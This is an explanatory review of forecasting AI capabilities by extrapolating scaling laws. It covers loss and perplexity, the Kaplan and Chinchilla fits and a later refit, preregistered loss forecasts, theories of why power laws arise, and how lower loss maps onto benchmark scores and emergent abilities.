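# Extrapolating AI capabilities from model scale and web-scale data: assumptions and limits

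## What is being projected and from what

To forecast artificial intelligence (AI) by extrapolating from scale, a forecaster looks at how much language models improved as developers made them larger and trained them on more text, and infers what still larger models, trained on still more data, will be able to do. The method took its present form from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. Many forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work now rely on that curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, identifies three points on which forecasters disagree: scaling,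 how fast AI will spread through society, and how suddenly its abilities will grow.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose the text is "She put the ice cream back in the freezer so it would not" and the next token in the original is "melt". An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly, so it gives "melt" about one chance in 200,000. A partly trained model might give it 10 percent, and a good model 80 percent.

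The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. The newsletter Construction Physics describes training as a loop that gives the model an input, compares its output with the correct one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Text suits this loop because each token is the correct output for the text before it, so a single paragraph supplies a training example at every token without anyone having to label it.

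The standard measure of a model's error is the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens, as a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning explains. In the ice cream example, the loss is 12.2 for the even spread, 2.30 for the 10 percent guess and 0.22 for the 80 percent guess. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss between two tokens. Researchers measure loss on text they kept out of training. It cannot reach zero, because the ice cream sentence might just as well have ended in "drip", and no model could rule that out. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

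A loss figure means little unless the reader knows the test text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). OpenAI's recent figures were measured on the company's own code, so they cannot be compared with a loss on web pages. According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it had OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer.

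The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model through next-token prediction on a very large body of data. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever earned high scores. In the November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's latent abilities and the later steps as ways of drawing them out. He also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raises ability drastically without lowering the loss.

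People usually want a model to perform some downstream task, and they measure how well it does so with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. MMLU, for years the best known, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 43.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.8 percent for human experts. Benchmark scores have a maximum, and models now reach it quickly; Sarma and colleagues estimate that a leading benchmark usually remains useful for less than two years. Loss is not close to such a limit, which is much of its appeal to forecasters, but it only indirectly measures what they want to forecast.

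### Power laws and training compute

The curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted are power laws. In the simplest case, with loss *L*, parameter count *N*, a constant *k* and an exponent α,

L = (k / N)^α

Multiply *N* by some factor and *L* shrinks by the same proportion wherever one starts. Kaplan and colleagues found α to be about 0.076 when data were plentiful, so each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. A model with a loss of 4.00 would go to 3.36, then 2.82, then 2.37. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

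log L = α log k − α log N

which is a straight line with slope −α. That is why charts of scaling have logarithmic axes, and also why they can mislead the eye: the line looks steady, yet at this exponent halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. A pure power law also heads for zero, so later fits add a constant for the irreducible loss.

Besides *N*, a developer can increase *D*, the number of tokens in training. The two together fix the training compute *C*, the total arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP):

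C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to change the parameters requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. When they counted every operation for six smaller models, their totals were all within 10 percent of this approximation. The approximation assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token. "Mixture of experts" models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so *N* must count only those.

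"Larger" is ambiguous for the same reason. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly the same compute as Chinchilla. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but scored higher on MMLU, at 67.6 percent compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Anyone who extrapolates from scale has to specify whether parameters, training tokens, or compute is growing, and how the other two change with it.

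### The scaling hypothesis

Falling loss is a statistical regularity, but the claim that it leads to general intelligence is much bolder. The best-known statement of that claim is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the essayist Gwern wrote in 2020, just after the release of GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they need only train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" as the easiest way to do well on all the data.

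Gwern argues that predicting text should lead to reasoning because, once a model has learned the simpler regularities, only something like understanding can lower its error further. The argument follows the loss as it falls, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers that to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, after the model has learned which words tend to appear together. Further gains are tiny. For example, always matching "she" to a woman's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern locates reasoning in the remaining gap, where a model still makes errors such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt or losing track of who in a story is dead.

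Gwern had long thought this too simple. Learning the useful signal might require more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different architecture, or models might keep learning surface facts forever. GPT-3 changed his mind. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to, and its loss followed the same curve as that of smaller models. This is evidence against his most pessimistic doubts, but it comes from one model and one jump in size, and it does not show where improvement from scaling stops. His later predictions have a mixed record. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, he expected the largest vision models to become robust to images doctored to fool them, without further research. His 2025 annotation reads "not yet proven". He was right about the direction of progress in video generation and mathematics.

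Weaker forms of the hypothesis are common. Gwern attributed to DeepMind, as of 2020, the view that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each function of a mammalian brain and can then scale each one up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats the argument that learning and planning are both kinds of search, so more compute means more search and more intelligence, but adds that models must grow in step with vast quantities of high-quality data. Others accept that scaling works but deny that it is enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes two prominent researchers who hold this view, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever holds that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that a new age of research has begun, with bigger computers. The weakest form is the claim that loss falls predictably with scale, which most of the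 doubters accept.

### The argument in six premises

To get from past training runs to a forecast of what AI will do, one needs most of the following.

1. Loss will keep falling as the fitted curves predict. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues found spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, but *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that such "laws" are empirical fits, whose exponents can change with something as mundane as how developers preprocess the data. If the curves flatten, a larger run buys less than its planners paid for.
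2. Lower loss will bring new abilities. OpenAI pairs a log-perplexity of 0.99 with the fluent conversation of GPT-3.5, and one of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics. Without such a link, loss could fall on schedule and leave models no more useful than before.
3. Enough data of the right quality will exist. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens and the biggest current models on tens of trillions, against a stock of good, accessible text that the research group Epoch AI put at around 300 trillion, according to Construction Physics. If the supply gives out, extra parameters run into diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues saw whenever they held the data fixed.
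4. The gains will be worth the cost. A curve can be perfectly accurate and still stop mattering, because companies will not pay for the next tenfold increase.
5. Some reference point, often the human brain, tells how far there is to go. A forecaster who lacks one can predict improvement but cannot put a date on machines matching people.
6. What holds for text holds for other domains. Robotics has no ready-made stock of data like the web, and if the pattern does not carry over, AI could outdo every programmer and still be unable to fold a shirt.

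Not every forecast needs all of these assumptions. A forecast about software alone does not need the sixth, and only a forecast that gives a date for human-level AI needs the fifth. The first depends on the third, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curves to runs that never used the same data twice, and the curves may not hold for a developer who has to repeat text.

AI could keep improving even if a premise of the extrapolation proved false. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 sit close together on OpenAI's chart of loss, although they are almost three years apart. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. A sceptic who correctly predicted roughly flat loss, and expected abilities to stall as a result, would have badly underestimated the later models.

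### Scale and calendar time

That episode illustrates the difference between extrapolating over scale and extrapolating over calendar time, which forecasts often blur. Extrapolating over scale predicts roughly what loss a model will reach if someone trains it with a given amount of compute. Extrapolating over calendar time predicts a date, which requires assuming that money, chips, data and ideas will keep arriving as they have.

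The scaling law and the time trend look alike as long as compute grows steadily. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, fivefold growth multiplies the loss by 5^−0.05, or about 0.92, each year, which is a fall of 8 percent. If compute only doubled each year, the loss would fall by about 3 percent a year. The time trend would then be less than half as steep, even though the scaling law had not changed.

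GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The earlier pattern would have called for about 10^27 FLOP, but chips were scarce and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the first line would have been far off within months. Release dates cannot show whether the relationship between loss and compute also changed.

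Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to derive a forecast of AI capability from a forecast of compute. They measure capability by time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves through experiments that also use compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves that of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the horizon reaches one month in 2033 rather than 2029. The model assumes that only compute, never research labour, limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this is contestable, and it is more so now that Pachocki credits AI with meaningful contributions to the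 design of OpenAI's latest models.

The effects of scale and algorithmic progress are hard to separate even in principle, because some algorithmic improvements help much only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might save a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Progress from such a technique is due to both the idea and the scale.

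Time trends are also limited to tasks that models can already do a little. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI systems could do at the time. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

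## Predicting loss at larger scale

To predict a large model's loss before training it, developers train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into four stages. First, the developer chooses a recipe, which fixes the architecture, data and hyperparameters for each compute budget. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The developer then trains a model at each budget, producing a series called a scaling ladder, and measures every model's loss on the same text. Finally, a fitting algorithm finds the constants of the curve. Errors at any stage carry over into the forecast, and the best-known dispute about scaling laws arose at a stage well before the fitting.

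### Splitting compute between parameters and data

The dispute was over how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. For two years, developers had mostly followed the earlier advice, training increasingly large models, with up to 530 billion parameters, on about as many tokens as GPT-3.

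The two groups had trained different things. Most of the models that Kaplan and colleagues used were small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and all of them shared one number of training tokens and one learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

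- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against size, the loss at a given budget forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size.
- They fitted a single formula to all the runs.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" uses three methods to estimate the exponent *a*, assuming the best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute. The methods give 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. The paper also tests the two estimates directly by training a model of each recommended size at 10^21 FLOP. The 2.8-billion-parameter model it recommended reached a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model recommended by Kaplan and colleagues' estimate.

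Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers lower the learning rate during a run, and the loss improves as they do. Some of the older losses were measured partway through a long schedule, before that improvement, so they understated how well short runs could do. At small budgets, the fit therefore favoured models that were too small and trained for too long, which made the best model size seem to grow too quickly with budget.

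*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes two later studies that found other causes of the discrepancy. Porian and colleagues resolved it by counting the computation in the model's last layer, adjusting how long the learning rate takes to warm up at the start of training, and tuning the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) separately at each scale. Lowering the learning rate is not among these changes. Pearce and Song traced much of the discrepancy to the way the 2020 study counted parameters, which left out the embedding, a table that converts tokens into numbers and takes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Chinchilla's advice to scale parameters and data equally has held up under this scrutiny.

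Tuning hyperparameters thoroughly may matter more for fitting a scaling law than how parameters are counted. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. Six different ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. But when they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each scale, no law was visible. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one required 256. Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If the models are carelessly tuned, losses will therefore tend to be too high at the smallest scales, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic.

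### The formula, with numbers

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the irreducible loss. *A*/*N*^α is the additional loss from having only *N* parameters, even if training made the best possible use of them. *B*/*D*^β is the additional loss from training on only *D* tokens. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

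The fitting algorithm adjusts the five constants to bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the measured ones. It squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot distort the whole curve. Because such a search can get stuck on a mediocre fit, Hoffmann and colleagues started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values and kept the best result. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

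For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are

A / N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B / D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If the developer has a hundred times more compute and splits the increase equally, *N* and *D* each grow tenfold. The penalties shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, or about 6 percent, and halves the part of the loss that can be removed.

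The formula also yields the best split. At the optimum, a 1 percent increase in parameters must reduce the loss by as much as a 1 percent increase in tokens, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C ≈ 6ND gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If the developer keeps to that split, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published constants give an exponent of about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute leaves about 70 percent of the removable loss.

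### Two fits to the same runs

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from a chart. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, to within about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

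They found two reasons for the difference. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the original search averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger the algorithm's stopping rule too early. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed this. The same fault explains why the paper's error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The published constants also imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the paper's other two methods supported 20. The refit gives about 20 as well, which resolves this old discrepancy.

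So the correction strengthened Chinchilla's practical advice, but it moved the floor:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit | | | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The published and refit curves describe the same experiments, but their floors, the lowest loss any model could reach, differ by 0.127. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers predicted loss by 0.123 with the published constants but by only 0.088 with the refit. After that increase, the published curve reaches 1.814, which is below the refit's floor of 1.817.

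This can happen because the algorithm has to infer *E* from a slight bend in the curve, at losses well above the floor. Within the range of the data, a higher floor with steeper exponents gives almost the same losses as a lower floor with shallower ones, so forecasts for a somewhat larger model barely depend on which is right. The further the forecaster extrapolates, the more the forecast depends on *E*. Even in the refit, the standard error of *E* is 0.03, so a band of two standard errors on either side is 0.12 wide. This matters to anyone who, like Gwern, expects reasoning to lie in the last stretch of removable loss, because the refit leaves Chinchilla with about a third less removable loss than the published constants do.

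Other scaling data have the same problem as Chinchilla's. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four scaling ladders from the literature and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most pessimistic needed 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic to reach the same loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard method missed the best fit, with an error 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible. But a better search does not remove the problem, since on an artificial ladder they found two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit that still disagreed by a factor of 75.

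Those factors are so large because the curves are flat. On the published constants, a 1 percent error in Chinchilla's predicted loss is equivalent to an error of about 1.7 times in compute. A forecast can therefore predict loss very accurately and still be quite wrong about how much money it will take to reach that loss.

### Delphi and the test of a forecast in advance

A preregistered forecast, published before the large run ends, is a stricter test than a curve drawn through finished runs. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, preregistered a forecast in 2026 for its Delphi family of models. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of the smaller models, describes a single recipe that converts any compute budget into a complete configuration. The budgets run from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. All the models use the same architecture, and their training data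 come from the same sources of web text, code and mathematics. The learning rate also follows a rule, roughly halving when the number of tokens grows tenfold.

The team fitted a scaling law to the small models and used it to predict the final loss of the largest, which Marin trained with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.2 percent, although the run used 300 times as much compute as the forecast had required. On the published Chinchilla constants, a 300-fold increase in compute that ends at Chinchilla's own level lowers the loss by about 15 percent, so the error was tiny compared with the change the team had to predict. The error is equivalent to a difference of roughly a tenth in compute. This is strong evidence that extrapolation over this distance can work, but it comes from modest scales. The largest Delphi run used about a sixth as much compute as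 Chinchilla, a model from 2022.

Marin has since tried again with a mixture-of-experts model that has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 and the run ended lower. The model did better than predicted, but the difference still counts as a forecasting error.

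The Delphi team also forecast scores on three benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Below about 10^21 FLOP the models score close to chance, so there is no trend in accuracy to extend, and Marin works in two steps. The team first extrapolates a smoother quantity, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and then converts it into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to a separate pool of models. When van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead fitted an ordinary curve directly to the GSM8K accuracy of the smaller Delphi models, it missed the largest model's score of 25.9 percent by 13 percentage points.

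One accurate forecast does not show how far off the next might be. Forecasters usually express that uncertainty as an interval, but the usual intervals are too narrow. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated a scaling ladder modelled on Pythia, an open family of language models, and computed standard 95 percent intervals for larger scales. The intervals covered the held-out results only 61 percent of the time. The standard calculation assumes that the formula is correct and that the measured losses scatter randomly around it. Beyond the range of the data, most of the error comes from the formula itself, and the interval does not include that error.

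Their remedy is to hold out some runs, measure how far the fitted law misses them, and use the size of those misses as the margin. In the simulation, intervals meant to cover 90 percent of results covered 89.7 percent. This should help, but it assumes that misses on the held-out runs resemble later ones, which can fail to hold in a long extrapolation. Synthetic data cannot establish how often that happens.

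Delphi's success is compatible with the wide spread that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, even though Delphi is one of their four ladders. Marin made a single forecast, for models that all followed the recipe's own split between parameters and tokens, and it was right. Mlodozeniec and Frei considered every five-constant curve that fits the finished ladder as well as the standard one does, and measured how far apart those curves would be when extrapolated by another factor of 300. A forecaster can pick a good curve from that set even if the data haven't ruled out the bad ones. Confidence should come from a record of forecasts made in advance, and that record is still very short.

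### When to trust the curve

A scaling law applies only to the training recipe it was fitted on. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss is noticeably worse when the learning-rate schedule is more than 25 percent longer than the run. If only some of the runs used to fit a scaling law had this mistake, it would bend the curve. When a laboratory switches to a better recipe, its old curve will predict losses that are too high. Delphi's law is narrower still, because it covers only compute-optimal training. A developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run will train it on many more tokens than is compute-optimal, and has to estimate separately how much higher the loss will be than that of a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

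The kinds of data used for training and for testing also have to stay the same. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.86 on Hacker News comments, so a forecast made for one mixture of text is of little use for another. Averages can also hide diverging trends. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares how quickly the loss of 255 models, trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, falls on different kinds of text, including regional varieties of English. If loss on one kind falls with compute C as C^−a and on another as C^−b, the ratio between them changes as C^(b−a). The overall loss can therefore fall smoothly while the relative gap between one group's English and another's steadily widens.

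Finally, the extrapolation assumes that no new obstacle appears at larger scale, such as a shortage of fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, which is most of the 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates to exist. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a hint of another problem in their own runs, as they got different slopes when they fitted the best model size separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the compute range. They left this curvature out of their projections, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for large compute budgets.

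The formula is also wrong at the extremes. As *D* approaches zero, it predicts an infinite loss, whereas a model that has learned nothing gives every token equal probability and has a finite loss. And it implies that adding parameters always helps, even when data are so scarce that a real network would start to memorise them. These errors don't harm forecasts in the middle of the range.

### Why power laws arise

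A theory that explains the scaling curves could indicate where they end. Kaplan and colleagues mention an early, admittedly rough idea that the exponent is about one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. The reasoning can be illustrated with a learner that predicts each new case from the most similar one it knows. If cases differ along *d* dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest known case takes 2^d times as many cases, so the error falls as a power of about 1/*d*. By this rule, the 2020 exponent of 0.076 would mean about 13 features, and Chinchilla's 0.34 about 3. Both exponents describe English text, so these counts clearly should not be taken literally. Much of the difference between the exponents comes from whether the formula includes a floor on the loss.

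Maloney, Roberts and Sully, in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, locate the power law in the data. One can break a dataset down into statistical patterns and rank them by how much of the variation each one explains. In natural data, this contribution itself follows a power law. Suppose that the *k*-th pattern contributes an amount proportional to k^−(1+a), and that a model with *n* parameters can capture roughly the top *n* patterns. What it misses is the sum of all the rest:

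Σ (k > n) k^−(1+a) ≈ n^−a / a

That is a power law in the number of parameters. A similar argument applies to the amount of data, since a small sample reveals only the most prominent patterns. Whichever is scarcer limits the model's performance, so in this theory it is best to increase both together, much as the Chinchilla experiments suggest. The theory also predicts that the loss levels off once the model has learned all the patterns, since a real dataset has a finite number of them. The mathematics is exact only for a simplified type of network, so it shows that data with this structure are enough to produce scaling laws, but not whether they are the reason language models have them.

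Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* instead explains loss by the model's internal structure. A language model has to represent far more features than its width, which is the number of values it uses to describe each token, so the features overlap and interfere. This interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width. The layers mostly reduce error by averaging, as repeated measurements do, which adds a loss proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width² × depth. If the ratio of width to depth stays fixed, as Kaplan and colleagues advise, N grows as the cube of the width, and both losses fall as N^(−1/3). That exponent of 0.33 is close to the 0.34 of the published Chinchilla fit and the 0.35 of the refit.

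The theories differ on what would stop the improvement. In Maloney and colleagues' theory, the data sets the limit, and a larger network gains nothing once the dataset is exhausted. In Liu's account, widening and deepening the network keeps reducing those two losses by ever smaller amounts, and a different architecture might change the exponent.

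## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

Someone could predict a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a body of ordinary text, and few of those tokens require algebra or debugging to predict. Forecasters usually predict the loss first and then use a second curve to convert it into a benchmark score, much as Marin did with Delphi.

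### The two-step method

The second curve is normally S-shaped, because scores have a floor and a ceiling. A common form is

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where *L* is the loss, *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is the distance from there to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway up, and *k* sets the steepness. Take a four-option test with the invented values b = 0.25, a = 0.70, L₀ = 1.9 and k = 20. A model with a loss of 2.1 scores 26 percent, one with 1.9 scores 60 percent, and one with 1.7 scores 94 percent. At losses above 2.1 the score barely moves. A forecaster who has tested only models from that region can't tell where the climb will begin or how steep it will be.

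Loss is a convenient link between scale and task performance because two models with the same loss tend to get similar scores on tasks, even if one has more parameters and the other trained on more tokens. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies that found this, then shows how often the relationship between loss and scores fails.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tests the method on past results from 36 model sizes across 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers fitted the curve without the strongest models' scores, then compared its predictions with those scores. For whole benchmarks, such as MMLU, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Individual tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of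 more than 200, were less predictable. The error was under 10 percent for over half of them but much larger for some, and steep rises were hard to predict from models that still scored badly.

Some of the noise comes from the format of the questions. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* compares three formats for MMLU. When models chose a letter from A to D, the best model scored 82.0 percent, but scale explained only 28 percent of the variation in the models' loss on the answers. When models had to continue the question with the text of the answer, scale explained 68 percent, but the best score fell to 57.7 percent. In a hybrid format, which lists the options and measures the probability of the letter and the text together, scale explained 61 percent and the best score was 81.3 percent. The same models can therefore look unpredictable on a benchmark in one format and fairly predictable in another,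 even when the questions are the same.

### Finnveden's extrapolations

A widely cited early forecast of this kind is a post on the forum LessWrong by Finnveden (2020), *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He took OpenAI's published scores for eight models, the largest of them GPT-3, and sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. To make the categories comparable, he rescaled each score:

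normalised score = (score − chance) / (best possible score − chance)

He then plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss rather than its size. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones, so the small models were unusually good for their size. A line through scores plotted against size would therefore have understated what a larger, efficiently trained model gains.

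Scores in most categories rose at similar rates along fairly straight lines, and GPT-3's scores were close to those extrapolated from the smaller models. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. In arithmetic and unscrambling, scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose sharply. Finnveden attributed this to the tasks being narrow. Each depends on a trick, and a model that has started to learn the trick can soon apply it nearly every time.

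Those two categories also made overall progress seem to accelerate more than it did. OpenAI's average across all benchmarks curved sharply upwards at the end, but it gave arithmetic extra weight because ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic, while the average category had about 4.5. When Finnveden weighted the categories equally, most of the acceleration disappeared.

He extended the trends with both straight lines and S-curves, and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out the compute needed. Near-best scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times more compute, or about $1 billion at 2020 prices, and he thought models would more likely than not reach them by the time compute had grown by a factor of 100,000 to a million. He wrote that no result on these benchmarks would be much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

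A little over a year later, he checked the curves against Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) reports that its average score was on trend. PaLM did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, about as predicted on common sense and reading, and worse on completing sentences, working out what pronouns refer to, and factual questions. PaLM-2 deviated from the curves in much the same way in 2023. OpenAI had published only four of the more than 20 GPT-4 scores that Finnveden needed, and their average was also on trend. GPT-4 did better than predicted on school science questions, worse on pronouns and on reading that involves arithmetic, and as predicted on choosing the right ending for a passage.

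Training compute grew roughly 65-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so this is a decent record over a large range, though it looks a little better than it is. Finnveden pointed out that algorithms had improved since GPT-3, which should have lifted PaLM above a curve fitted to the older models, so a result on the curve was slightly disappointing. The weights in the average are arbitrary. PaLM-2's size came from a press leak and GPT-4's compute from an outside estimate, so either model could be misplaced on the horizontal axis. By then the Chinchilla results had also replaced the scaling law he had used, and under the new law the same scores implied faster progress per unit of compute.

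### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of sudden rises like the one in arithmetic. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 series scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA series until about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help until about 10^23 FLOP.

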